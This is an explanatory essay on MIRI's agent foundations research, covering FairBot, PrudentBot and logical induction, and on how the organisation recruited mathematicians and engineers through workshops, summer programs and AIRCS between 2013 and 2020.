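4. By Löb's theorem, "a and b" is provable, and both programs cooperate.

FairBot still defects against a program that always defects. There is a very short proof that such a program defects, so if arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that it cooperates. FairBot's search fails, so it defects and gets 1 point instead of 0. Löb's theorem can't be used to prove that the defector cooperates. Using it would require proving in arithmetic that if "the defector cooperates" is provable, then it is true. Because the defector does not cooperate, this amounts to proving in arithmetic that "the defector cooperates" is unprovable there, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent.

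FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 points when defecting would earn 3. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The second proof may use an extra axiom stating that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself, because ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against an unconditional defector.

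A game theorist could easily think of testing the opponent against a defector, but would need a good understanding of Gödel's theorem to see that the test requires a stronger system of axioms. A logician would know about the axioms but have no particular reason to think about cooperation. This kind of research goes faster when one person can see both. Still, the paper has six authors, so a team can pool such knowledge, as long as someone notices that a theorem from one field answers a question in the other.

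FairBot as described is an idealisation, because its search for a proof would never end if no proof existed. A real program would have to stop at proofs of some maximum length, and Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for that case. He hoped his paper would interest both game theorists and logicians. According to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a version of the FairBot paper appeared at a workshop of an AI conference, and Critch's theorem appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. FairBot's cooperation with itself is still a standard example, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes the derivation in an appendix.

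### Where probability comes in

FairBot acts only on certainties, so it cannot use the knowledge that an opponent will very probably cooperate. Most reasoning about other people or complicated programs yields only probabilities. MIRI's researchers therefore also needed probability theory, in a form that works for facts a reasoner has not had time to prove.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with ordinary probability theory using a digit of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, the theory requires a perfect reasoner to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

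Their solution, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 50% offers to buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

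Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for later and later digits. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold one share per digit would take in 20 cents and pay out 10 on average, and the trader's profits would grow without limit. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to calculate the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that good reasoning about unproved statements should have. They designed logical inductors for only two of these: a computer can calculate the prices, and no fast trader can exploit them. The other ten follow from those two. The idea of using bets came from the philosophy of probability, where Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had asked for a standard that reasoners with limited powers could meet. To turn that idea into a definition, the team also needed logic and the theory of efficient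 computation. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full version, presents the result as a first step towards a theory of agents that must reason about themselves with limited deductive power.

In October 2016 Jessica Taylor, one of the five authors, used this work to explain what an ideal MIRI researcher does. Such a researcher can think about difficult philosophical problems and formalise parts of them mathematically. The researchers studying logical uncertainty began with a vague question about reasoning well. They turned some of their thoughts into exact requirements and algorithms, proved that some things were possible and others impossible, and finally found a way to meet many of the requirements at once. Taylor hoped for much more work of this kind. Olympiad contestants practise only the last part of this process, because somebody else has already stated the problem.

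### Why universities seldom train such people

Universities teach all of these subjects, but usually to different students. Provability logic is part of mathematical logic, game theory is taught mostly to economists, and philosophy departments cover arguments about rational betting. A reader with a computer science degree told Helm that he had not taken seven of the courses on the list, including machine learning, functional programming and program verification. Helm thought a typical mathematics or computer science degree included no functional programming courses.

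It was even harder to find a course in turning philosophy into mathematics. A small academic field called formal epistemology covers that skill, but MIRI could not find a standard class or textbook in it that it would strongly recommend. This was partly because MIRI had a low opinion of what philosophers taught. Helm would have added many philosophy and psychology courses if he had not thought most of them "horribly wrong". He sent people to Yudkowsky's blog posts instead, and admitted that this made MIRI look crazy to outsiders.

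Graduate schools also reward depth in a single field. Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of "Logical Induction", found that the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helped with agent foundations, and that later classes helped much less. A doctoral student who chooses classes on that basis will look unfocused to most supervisors.

The required knowledge may not take long to acquire. The proof that FairBot cooperates with itself is a few lines long, and Soares had learned logic and model theory only a few months before MIRI hired him. If able people can learn the background that quickly, a ten-year shortage must have had another cause. Perhaps few people can do the formalising that Taylor described, or few of those who can were interested in MIRI's problems.

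### Choosing problems that mathematicians would like

MIRI also chose its problems partly with recruits in mind. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript of Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky's 2013 meeting with three friendly critics: Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

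Muehlhauser gave several reasons for moving MIRI from strategy to technical research at the beginning of that year. He thought that nobody else was going to make the technical progress, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to design a safe AI. Academics were also more interested in technical work, and it seemed to attract "higher-g thinkers" more easily than strategy did (g is psychologists' term for general intelligence). He wanted the smartest people in the world to work on the technical problems and then think about strategy. He was already inviting workshop participants to a reading group on a draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

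Steinhardt called this oversimplified. He said that people have different skills and that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best ones for the job. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI and less with whichever academics would pay attention to it.

Yudkowsky found it hard to say what the job required. When Karnofsky asked him what he had that academics lacked, Yudkowsky described "a rare combination of things", including the habit of attacking one's own ideas, as computer security experts do, and applying the same scientific standards to Friendly AI as to everything else. He said that if he could have described the skills clearly, he would have written exercises to teach them. Karnofsky thought academics would show the same habits once they took the subject seriously. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky was judging people by whether they agreed with him,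 and advised MIRI not to judge newcomers on their proposals until they had spent at least 100 hours on the subject.

The most revealing exchange was about the "Löbian obstacle", then one of MIRI's main research problems. The obstacle is that an agent can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is sound. Löb's theorem, which also lets FairBot cooperate, rules out such a proof, because an agent that had one could prove every statement, including false ones.

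Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI worked on this problem because any safe AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said it might turn out not to be an obstacle. He valued it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on, and such parts of Friendly AI were extremely difficult to find. He thought stating it clearly had been perhaps half the work. He also thought it would teach researchers something about how an agent can reason about itself, though he granted that it might not.

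MIRI looked for logicians partly because it already had a problem they could work on. Steinhardt was much more excited about another question, how an AI could learn what people value when nobody can write it down. Yudkowsky agreed that there were other important problems, but he could not yet state them as crisply. Steinhardt pointed out that machine learning researchers had already started on his question, with programs that infer an expert driver's goals from how the expert drives. If MIRI had begun there, it would have needed people trained in statistics and machine learning, which universities already taught together.

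## How did the research workshops find mathematicians, and how many were hired?

MIRI found most of its mathematicians by inviting people to work on its problems for a week or more and watching who did well. Between 2014 and 2017 it hired at least twelve researchers, at least seven of whom had first attended one of its workshops or summer programs.

### From the reading list to a job offer

In a 2015 interview about jobs at MIRI, Bourgon said that people usually began by working alone, with one problem from the research guide and a textbook. He thought it a good sign if they came to understand the problem, and a better one if they had new ideas about it. MIRI could see from this whether they would learn mathematics because the problem interested them, whereas a degree shows that they can learn it for an exam.

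The next step for a candidate was to do work MIRI could see. In 2014 MIRI launched MIRIx, a program of local groups that studied or worked on its problems. Anybody could start one, at home if necessary, and MIRI paid for expenses such as snacks and drinks. Bourgon promised that MIRI would notice people who did well. MIRI also opened a research forum where outsiders could submit links to their writing, and a link appeared on the site after two upvotes. This let MIRI's researchers read a candidate's reasoning about an unsolved problem.

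Bourgon called a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area an essential part of applying. MIRI paid all the costs, including international flights. Participants heard a day or two of tutorials and then worked on the problems together. A week of this shows how someone behaves when nobody can yet state the problem properly, which a list of publications doesn't show. At the first workshop of 2015, for example, Scott Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture about the length of proofs and what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. It was later revised, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. MIRI eventually hired both men.

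A participant who impressed MIRI and liked the work could then do part-time research on contract. This let MIRI see whether the person kept producing results for months without much supervision, and let the person try the job before giving up another career. According to Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, these "research associates" were mostly unpaid collaborators until a successful fundraiser in the summer of 2015 allowed MIRI to pay them. He names seven people who did substantial work in that role, three of whom later joined the staff full-time.

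### The workshops of 2013

MIRI modeled its research workshops on a one-week experiment in November 2012, when four researchers produced the main result of a paper on truth and probability in logic. In April 2013 MIRI brought together twelve people for three weeks to find out which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute. Only five could stay throughout. Four one-week workshops followed, each with 8 to 13 participants. The September workshop was about decision theory, and those in July, November and December were about uncertainty over mathematical facts and the Löbian obstacle.

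The five attendance figures add up to 55, but MIRI counted only 35 different researchers, so many of the places went to people who had attended before. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. Most of the others were graduate students or independent researchers. Newcomers gave the experience a median score of 8.5 out of 10.

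MIRI opened an application form for future workshops in June. By the end of the year it had received 227 applications, not counting spam and applications from people who plainly could not do mathematical research. It had decided on 180 and was still considering the other 47. It judged 60 of the 180 applicants (a third) "promising", and 23 of those 60 (38%) attended a workshop that year. MIRI expected to hire two of the year's 35 participants (6%) in the first half of 2014.

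Dividing the two hires by the 227 applicants gives a misleading rate of less than 1%, because the April workshop took place before the form existed and at least 12 of the 35 participants did not come through it. MIRI already knew roughly half of the 23 who did. The form therefore brought in 11 or 12 people who were more or less strangers, about one for every 20 applications.

The figure of two hires also leaves out people who joined later. Abram Demski took part in the July workshop and joined the staff in 2017. Patrick LaVictoire, whose work on cooperation between programs was some of the best progress in April, joined in March 2015. With them, at least four of the 35 ended up at MIRI, about one in nine. This is a high yield for a few weeks of meetings, and it suggests that more workshops might have found more researchers. But MIRI had chosen these 35 carefully, so the next 35 might have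 been weaker.

### The applicants MIRI turned away

By the end of 2013 MIRI had rejected about 120 applicants, and it published nothing about what became of them. The counts of applications, invitations and hires don't show how many of the 120 could have done the research well. If two could have, MIRI's screening was very good and suitable people were scarce, but if twenty could have, the screening was poor. MIRI could have checked by inviting a few rejected applicants anyway and comparing them with the promising ones, or by looking them all up five years later.

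Another 37 applicants were promising but did not attend in 2013. Some may have come later or lost interest. Space was also limited, since the four workshops from July onwards had 43 places in total and returning researchers took some of them.

About 35 people had attended tutorials on problems they didn't know well, and Muehlhauser was also disappointed that more of them did not go on to do independent work. Their inexperience may have been one reason. He reported that the first-rate researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that it took more effort to follow than they were willing to spend.

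Muehlhauser also thought, though this is harder to check, that researchers made more progress when they saw a problem as part of Friendly AI. Someone with a mathematics journal in mind could work all day on closely related questions and produce nothing useful to MIRI, which itself judged what was useful. MIRI could fix unclear writing, and tried to do so with its 2014 agenda and research guide. But if Muehlhauser was right about motivation, an excellent logician who found the Löbian obstacle interesting only as logic was of limited help.

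### How Soares and Fallenstein joined

By the summer of 2013, Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google in Seattle, had read Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, and had begun donating to MIRI and studying mathematics from its course list. He studied for slightly under 500 hours while keeping his job. *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, which he posted in January 2014, describes how he organised this study.

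Soares then went to the December workshop, where he could compare his understanding with that of the other participants. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the seven short papers that came out of the workshop, one of which was his. Soon afterwards MIRI invited him to become a research associate in his spare time. When a reader asked why he didn't work there full-time, he answered that he should "certainly not be at the top of the list" if MIRI began to support new researchers, because others were just as driven and knew far more.

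In March, MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired him. It said he had shown at the workshop that he could contribute in various ways, including writing. He started in April, and about a year later he counted twelve papers since his workshop, nine of them as main author.

His case is the best evidence for the workshops. MIRI found a productive researcher in a week, though a conventional employer reading his CV would have seen a programmer with no research publications. Yet the workshop alone may not have been enough. According to the case studies in CFAR (2017), MIRI brought him on because Benya Fallenstein asked after him, and he thought that without her it would have taken him at least a couple more years to become involved. An equally able participant might have remained an associate if no researcher had asked after them.

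Fallenstein was the other hire of April 2014. MIRI already knew her, because she had been working with it while at the University of Vienna and had attended four of its workshops. It had discussed employing her full-time, but she was very reluctant to leave her doctoral program. After a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked this over with one of its staff, which helped her work out what bothered her and find a way to make the move that suited her.

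### Slower routes, 2014–2017

MIRI ran only one research workshop in 2014, to give its researchers time to write up results and recruit. By early 2015 there were 14 MIRIx groups around the world, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. MIRI also invited researchers to Berkeley for days or weeks at a time. Three of the eight visitors it named from 2014 later joined the staff: Garrabrant, Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

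Even so, Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) that the research program had grown less than he had wanted, "mostly due to insufficient staff capacity to launch new recruitment initiatives". This complicates MIRI's account of its shortage of researchers. MIRI could afford to send donors elsewhere, but it was short of operations staff, whom Muehlhauser considered easier to find than researchers. While he tried to hire more, he paid one contractor to look after MIRIx and another to organise the 2015 workshops.

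Six workshops took place in the summer of 2015, alongside a new summer fellows program. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) gives their purpose as loosening the "talent bottleneck". The workshops led directly to two job offers, one to Garrabrant and one to Mihály Bárász, the first author of the FairBot paper. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credits the two hires to the fundraiser as well as the workshops, so hiring depended on money as well as on finding good people. Garrabrant started that December. A year after the offers, MIRI (2016) still expected Bárász to join "at a future date", and he is not among the new staff it named for 2017.

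Seven of the researchers MIRI hired from 2014 to 2017 are known to have come through its workshops or summer programs:

| Researcher | Earlier contact with MIRI | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | Research collaboration, four workshops | 2014 |
| Nate Soares | Course list, December 2013 workshop, associate | 2014 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Workshops, joint paper | 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | Visit in 2014, workshop, paid associate, summer fellow | 2015 |
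| Abram Demski | July 2013 workshop, visit, paid associate, summer program | 2017 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Visit in 2014, summer fellow, paid associate | 2017 |
| Nick Tarleton | Summer fellow | 2017 |

Soares went from his first workshop to a full-time post in about four months, but that was unusual. Demski took more than three years, partly because he was finishing a doctorate in computer science. A workshop's full effect therefore did not appear in that year's review.

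The other five were Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch in 2015, Ryan Carey in 2016, and Eisenstat and Jesse Liptrap in 2017. Carey had a junior, fixed-term post. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says the 2017 hires "included" the people it names, so the total of twelve is a minimum. The team grew by less than the number hired, because the researchers working on the machine learning agenda left for other projects in 2017, on good terms.

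Hiring was slowest in 2016, although MIRI held six research workshops, three of them on agent foundations, and helped to host a colloquium on AI safety that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. After doubling the team in 2015, it chose to spend time settling in the newcomers. It also put off hiring a type theorist to concentrate on other researchers. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) mentions a $75,000 grant for a project with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and a new postdoc. They could not fill the postdoc position in time and cancelled the project. In this case there was money but no suitable person, though one post with a short deadline is weak evidence of a shortage across the field.

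Some workshops were no longer meant for newcomers. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reports two workshops, one of which was a "veterans' workshop" on decision theory for staff and long-time collaborators. It could hardly bring in new people, though it may well have been better for research than another introductory week.

### The summer fellows

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) gave the organisers more time with each person. MIRI paid for it and CFAR ran it. The first lasted three weeks in the summer of 2015. It was a last-minute idea, and one reader of the announcement pointed out that most people would already have summer plans. Garrabrant was a graduate student at UCLA with a year left, and he was undecided between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. He chose MIRI and finished his doctorate in five months. He guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined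 six months later, but might have taken the postdoc.

Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at Berkeley, had assumed he would need several more years of training before he could contribute to AI safety research. In his case, the program helped by persuading him that he could begin at once, which screening could not have done.

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* credits the 2015 program with one full-time and two part-time researchers. It says 14 people, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors, attended the second program for 16 days. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, then had a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and three days of research together. The last three days included forecasting practice and individual conversations with MIRI's researchers.

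People disagreed about whether the program taught anything. Soares called the first program a resounding success. A participant replied that it wasn't clear anyone had gained new skills, and that new ideas, convictions and acquaintances were more than enough to explain the hires. Soares did not claim that the typical participant had become a better researcher. He counted the program a success because at least one very talented person had become an alignment researcher who otherwise would not have. This is a reasonable standard for a recruiter, but it also means that the program worked mainly by finding and persuading people who were already able, and so did little to increase the number of able people.

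Applications to MIRI and CFAR rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so the share they could accept fell from 40% to about 18%. MIRI (2018) called the 2018 applicant pool extremely strong. According to the announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, the 2018 program was free to attend and was to run from 27 June to 14 July. Six of MIRI's research interns also took part, and the program was more mathematical than the year before. At the end, participants wrote many analyses in a short time.

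The internships had become another long trial period. *2018 in review* (2019) says MIRI hosted nine research interns that year for an average of about two and a half months, at a total cost of roughly $170,000. This comes to about $19,000 each. MIRI was interested in hiring three of them and had made offers to two. Higher pay helped it attract interns, especially engineers, whom it would otherwise have struggled to get.

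The fifth summer program ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. By then applicants had to pass an interview, and the organisers were looking for people who could find good questions as well as answer them. MIRI was also recruiting through AIRCS, a separate series of workshops for programmers.

### CFAR's part

CFAR also helped MIRI recruit outside the summer program. Someone who had worked at CFAR recalled in 2021 that most of its effort between 2015 and 2018 went into other things, but that its staff watched for people at ordinary workshops who might suit MIRI. Taylor attended one in January 2015, when she was planning to do machine learning research at Google, and used it to think about her career. She estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR. LaVictoire thought CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about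 30% to about 60%.

These are guesses about what people would otherwise have done, and CFAR collected them to show its own value. Its broader evaluation is more cautious. CFAR had 894 alumni by June 2017. It counted 15 whose main contribution was working at or with MIRI and whose expected impact it thought it had increased. By its own rating, programs focused on AI did about 3.3 times as much good per participant as ordinary workshops. But roughly half the alumni never answered the survey, and people already set on AI safety were more likely to choose those programs.

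CFAR also interviewed 22 of the alumni it thought most influential, most of whom it had recognised as especially promising when they arrived. Twelve worked directly on AI risk, and all of them had known about the subject beforehand. This fits the sceptical participant's view that the programs did more to find good people than to develop them.

MIRI's search was also narrow. All six researchers it hired in 2014 and 2015 already had ties to CFAR or the community around LessWrong, including Critch, who had helped found CFAR. This made sense, because people in that community had heard of the problem and cared about it. But a logician who had never read LessWrong was unlikely to apply, so MIRI's difficulty in hiring is mostly evidence about how many suitable people there were in and near that community.

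Soares nevertheless told CFAR that the research team had been heavily talent-constrained from 2013 to 2016. He said that if one of its researchers had not joined, the team would most likely have been smaller, because MIRI had no substitute. But a mathematician involved in the 2015 summer program recalled that, besides the two excellent researchers MIRI gained, several others were willing to join. The mathematician would "totally vote to hire" them if MIRI had more money and staff. Soares may have thought less of those candidates. If he agreed about them, MIRI had found more mathematicians than it could pay and supervise.

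## What happened when MIRI tried to hire engineers in 2018–2020?

At the end of 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff in two years. Donations had risen sharply, and its newest projects needed programmers, whose skills MIRI expected to be "a lot easier to hire for". If the main obstacle had been a shortage of unusual mathematicians, hiring should have become much easier once MIRI could hire good programmers instead. This is an imperfect test, because MIRI also began to spend far more on recruiting and would probably have hired more people anyway.

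### The invitation

In the November 2018 announcement, Soares asked for generally capable people who "natively think in math or code" and took the alignment problem seriously. They had to be as good as a high-end Google programmer but did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or "a 1-in-a-million test score". By contrast, Muehlhauser had wanted mathematicians of Olympiad-medal standard in 2012.

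Other parts of the announcement narrowed the field further. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a strongly mathematical programming language that few companies use, and its staff often thought about their programs in terms of type theory. Soares warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. He also wrote that many people who now shared MIRI's outlook had at first found it weird, silly or wrong, and had changed their minds over months or years. Some of the programmers MIRI wanted would therefore take a long time to recruit.

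MIRI still wanted mathematicians, but it told donors that it was hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace" and through mostly the same routes as before (MIRI 2018).

### AIRCS and the Retraining Program

In February 2018, MIRI and CFAR began a series of four- to five-day workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page, participants paid nothing, even for flights, and came largely from groups such as functional programmers, who use languages like Haskell. CFAR (2019) reported that about half the teaching was on rationality and half on alignment. CFAR gave about a third of its staff time to the workshops.

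Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who spent about half his time at MIRI on recruiting and outreach, decided whom to admit to the workshops. Soares wrote that they were open only to people Shlegeris "arbitrarily" judged to be probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. Shlegeris seems to have applied this rule loosely, since one participant reported that MIRI had also invited an economist who did no computer science.

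MIRI ran eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, each with 15 to 20 participants, for a total of 240 to 320 places. By December 2019 it had hired six of the participants, or about one for every 40 to 53 places. There were fewer people than places because some came repeatedly. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer whom MIRI had already hired, attended eight or more workshops. If most of the participants who weren't hired were above the technical bar, something else must have kept them out. Many may not have wanted the job or been able to move to Berkeley.

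The workshops also helped other employers. CFAR counted 12 participants who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and it thought AIRCS had contributed to nine of these moves. MIRI hired fewer participants than it first expected. It had thought that about ten of the 2018 participants had good prospects of joining within a year, in addition to one who already had. The six hires cover both years, so at most five of those ten had joined by December 2019.

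The AI Safety Retraining Program paid technically skilled people to leave their jobs and study, which Open Philanthropy expected to take each person three to six months. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for the program. By September 2018, MIRI had made two grants totaling $54,000. Fourteen months later it had made only one more, although the money would have covered five in total at about $27,000 each. Shlegeris had met all three recipients while recruiting for MIRI.

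By then two of them had finished. Both had reproduced several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. One found a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist and hoped to work on safety later. The program taught machine learning, but in its new projects MIRI was looking for an alternative to the usual machine learning methods, so the program prepared people better for other employers than for MIRI.

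### Ten expected, five hired

In November 2018, Shlegeris said that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later, he answered questions on the EA Forum, where a reader who could find only two new engineers asked what had gone wrong. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had hired about five and would soon announce some of them, so he had been off by a factor of two. He was speaking for himself, not for MIRI.

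MIRI came closer to its broader goal of adding ten research staff in two years. MIRI (2019) reported in December that it had added eight, including one person on a six-month trial, and that a ninth would start in February 2020. This would bring the research team to 20, about twice its size two years earlier. Over the same two years, annual spending had risen from $2.1 million to about $6 million. MIRI was now adding about four research staff a year, compared with about three a year between 2014 and 2017, when it hired at least twelve. Looking for engineers as well as mathematicians had helped, but much less than one would expect from the number of good programmers.

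Shlegeris's main explanation was that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability than he had first thought. He had come to believe that small differences in competence led to large differences in output. The work involved very abstract computer science, and the code relied on advanced features of Haskell that make some programmers faster and more accurate but hinder those who find them hard to learn. Engineers also had to decide for themselves what to work on, which required a good understanding of the whole project.

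Rejecting good programmers for such reasons can be sensible. Suppose that every new engineer takes up one day a week of a senior researcher's time. A very strong engineer might save that researcher three days of work a week, and a slightly weaker one only half a day. Hiring the weaker engineer would slow the team down, even though that engineer might be valuable at a company with more routine work.

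Shlegeris advised applicants to learn Haskell and thought it might even be worth taking a job that used it. He felt awkward giving this advice because it prepared people for a single employer. MIRI also hired people who knew no Haskell.

He gave two further reasons. MIRI liked to get to know people well before making an offer, and he had become more convinced that internships and trials were worth the time. Some candidates he had met in 2019 might therefore have joined in 2020 without the pandemic. He also put more weight on cultural fit, by which he meant confidence that someone would do well with little direction.

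### The lack of managers

Shlegeris thought it plausible that if MIRI increased its "management capacity", it could hire engineers who were great in many ways but lacked some of the strengths it then required. MIRI was therefore probably turning away excellent engineers because nobody had time to direct them.

A lack of managers is easy to mistake for a lack of engineers, because both leave the same jobs empty. If Shlegeris was right, MIRI could have eased its shortage of engineers by looking for a good manager, who might have let it hire several people it already knew. More workshops might have found one more engineer who could work almost alone.

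There were reasons not to do this. MIRI had deliberately kept its management structure flat, and told donors that it prided itself on minimal bureaucracy and on letting researchers form their own views of what to do next. A manager would have taken away some of that freedom. The right manager would also have had to understand unusual, secret research, and such people may have been as rare as the engineers. In 2022, MIRI looked for executives who could run its projects independently and considered them hard to find. Still, MIRI chose the flat structure, and that choice caused part of its difficulty in hiring engineers.

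This matters for agent foundations because the same leaders ran both kinds of research, in the same office and with similar ideas about who would fit in. MIRI was still short of people to recruit and supervise newcomers, as it had been in 2015, although it now had much more money.

We can't tell from the comparison how many agent foundations researchers there were. A large supply of good programmers is no evidence that many people can turn a vague philosophical question into mathematics. Managers might also have helped less in agent foundations, since MIRI's mathematicians largely chose for themselves what to study. And MIRI put most of its recruiting effort into engineers in these years, so its slow hiring of mathematicians is poor evidence of how many it could have found.

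### A logician at AIRCS

Arthur Milchior, a logician from France, applied in 2019 after seeing a Facebook post by Shlegeris. The post urged every software engineer in effective altruism to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior did not quite fit this description, since he had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory (the study of simple abstract machines) and programmed only sometimes. But he needed a job, and he thought MIRI's research looked fun.

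He took an online quiz and had two one-hour interviews, one of them technical. MIRI then paid him to do a two-day programming project and invited him to an AIRCS workshop before deciding whether to offer him an internship. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go ahead for now.

Milchior published a long account of this, and Shlegeris replied in public, calling him really smart and a good programmer who had done well on the project. But even before the workshop, Shlegeris had guessed that Milchior didn't have enough background in AI safety to be a good fit immediately. He invited Milchior anyway because it would have been very good if it had worked out, and the workshop convinced him he had guessed right. He told Milchior he hoped they would keep in contact.

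Technical ability was therefore not the obstacle. Milchior said at the workshop that he doubted the risk from AI was as high as MIRI's staff believed, and one of them told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. MIRI had asked for people who took alignment seriously, and an engineer who must choose his own tasks needs to know why they matter. But people can learn about AI safety by reading, and Milchior was only applying for an internship. Kmett commented on Milchior's account that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at the time, although Milchior pointed out that Kmett already had an assistant. A larger organisation might have given Milchior a well-defined logic problem and let him learn the rest gradually.

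The workshop may also have shown him at his worst. In the exercises, participants worked on a personal problem, and one of his biggest was that he had no salary. The people teaching him how to solve it might also help decide whether to hire him, so he spent much of the time wondering what he could safely say. Shlegeris agreed that this was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better.

Milchior also left without knowing what a developer at MIRI would do, though he admitted that he had not asked directly. Soares had expected MIRI's secrecy to make recruiting harder, and Milchior could not tell whether his skills were useful. MIRI's *February 2020 newsletter* (2020) linked to Milchior's account and the discussion with staff, so MIRI was at least willing to let other applicants read it.

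### An applicant left waiting

In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, Viktoriya, a programmer in Russia, describes applying to be a software engineer at MIRI on 26 February 2020. She took a multiple-choice test run by Triplebyte, a company that screened programmers for employers. On 9 March Triplebyte told her that she had done particularly well on MIRI's test and offered to introduce her to other companies. Shlegeris sent her a rejection the same day.

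Triplebyte's praise doesn't prove that she had reached MIRI's standard. But Shlegeris also sent her a list of ways to impress him and get back into the process, each of which looked like about a week's work. She chose to complete eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. By her account, he was impressed and promised to tell her about the next steps. The extra task worked as it should, giving a promising applicant a second chance after a quick test had ruled her out.

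Two months later, Shlegeris wrote that the pandemic had disrupted MIRI's hiring and that he had put Viktoriya on a list of people to contact when it started again. She says nobody ever contacted her. Meanwhile, she had been worrying about the annual deadline for American H-1B visas. MIRI could apply at any time of year because it was exempt from the annual cap on these visas, but she found that out only later. She writes that if she had known, she could have applied for another job at MIRI that used her two years of machine learning experience.

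In February 2021 she asked on LessWrong, under the name "seed", why MIRI still advertised jobs if it wasn't hiring. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of CFAR, gave two reasons. MIRI was hiring less because of the pandemic, especially for jobs that usually began with an in-person internship. Some of its research programs had also slowed hiring because they were rethinking what to work on. Salamon knew of three recent hires, all for niche positions assisting particular people. She said MIRI should probably update its job advertisements but had been procrastinating. Another staff member then added both reasons to the website.

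Viktoriya came to believe that the pandemic was mostly an excuse. She thought that by the end of February 2020 MIRI no longer needed programmers and wanted people with new research ideas. She had predicted that MIRI would not resume hiring programmers afterwards and that nobody would contact her, and she says both predictions came true.

She was probably wrong about February. Two months earlier, MIRI had told donors it expected to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021 and run ten AIRCS workshops in 2020. It would have had little reason to plan so many workshops if it had already found enough programmers. But Salamon's second reason confirms her point that the pandemic could not explain the whole delay.

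A former recruiter for MIRI offered a more ordinary explanation in a comment on Viktoriya's post. MIRI had a system for tracking tasks, but it set no targets for how quickly staff should answer applicants or how many should get a reply. The recruiter usually found it easier to reject people than to decide whether to reject borderline candidates, who might suit the team in a year but not yet. Some of these candidates waited a long time or never heard back.

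Other readers replied that large technology companies also keep applicants waiting. Those companies can do so because they have plenty of other applicants. If MIRI was as short of people as it said, each promising applicant mattered much more to it, and checking for unanswered messages once a month would have taken little time. Viktoriya found a machine learning job in Germany, and later moved to the United States and joined SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. She is one case, and her account doesn't prove that she would have done well at MIRI.

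### The end of the engineering projects

The reason for hiring engineers had largely disappeared by the end of 2020. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares said the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the work was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline.

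Some of the staff on these projects left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them best. Others tried to rescue the projects or began different experiments. Training engineers for this work had been risky for both MIRI and the engineers, since MIRI no longer needed some of the specialised knowledge they had gained. MIRI had also been hiring slowly while the research was still promising, and it might have had to let more people go if Shlegeris had found all ten engineers.

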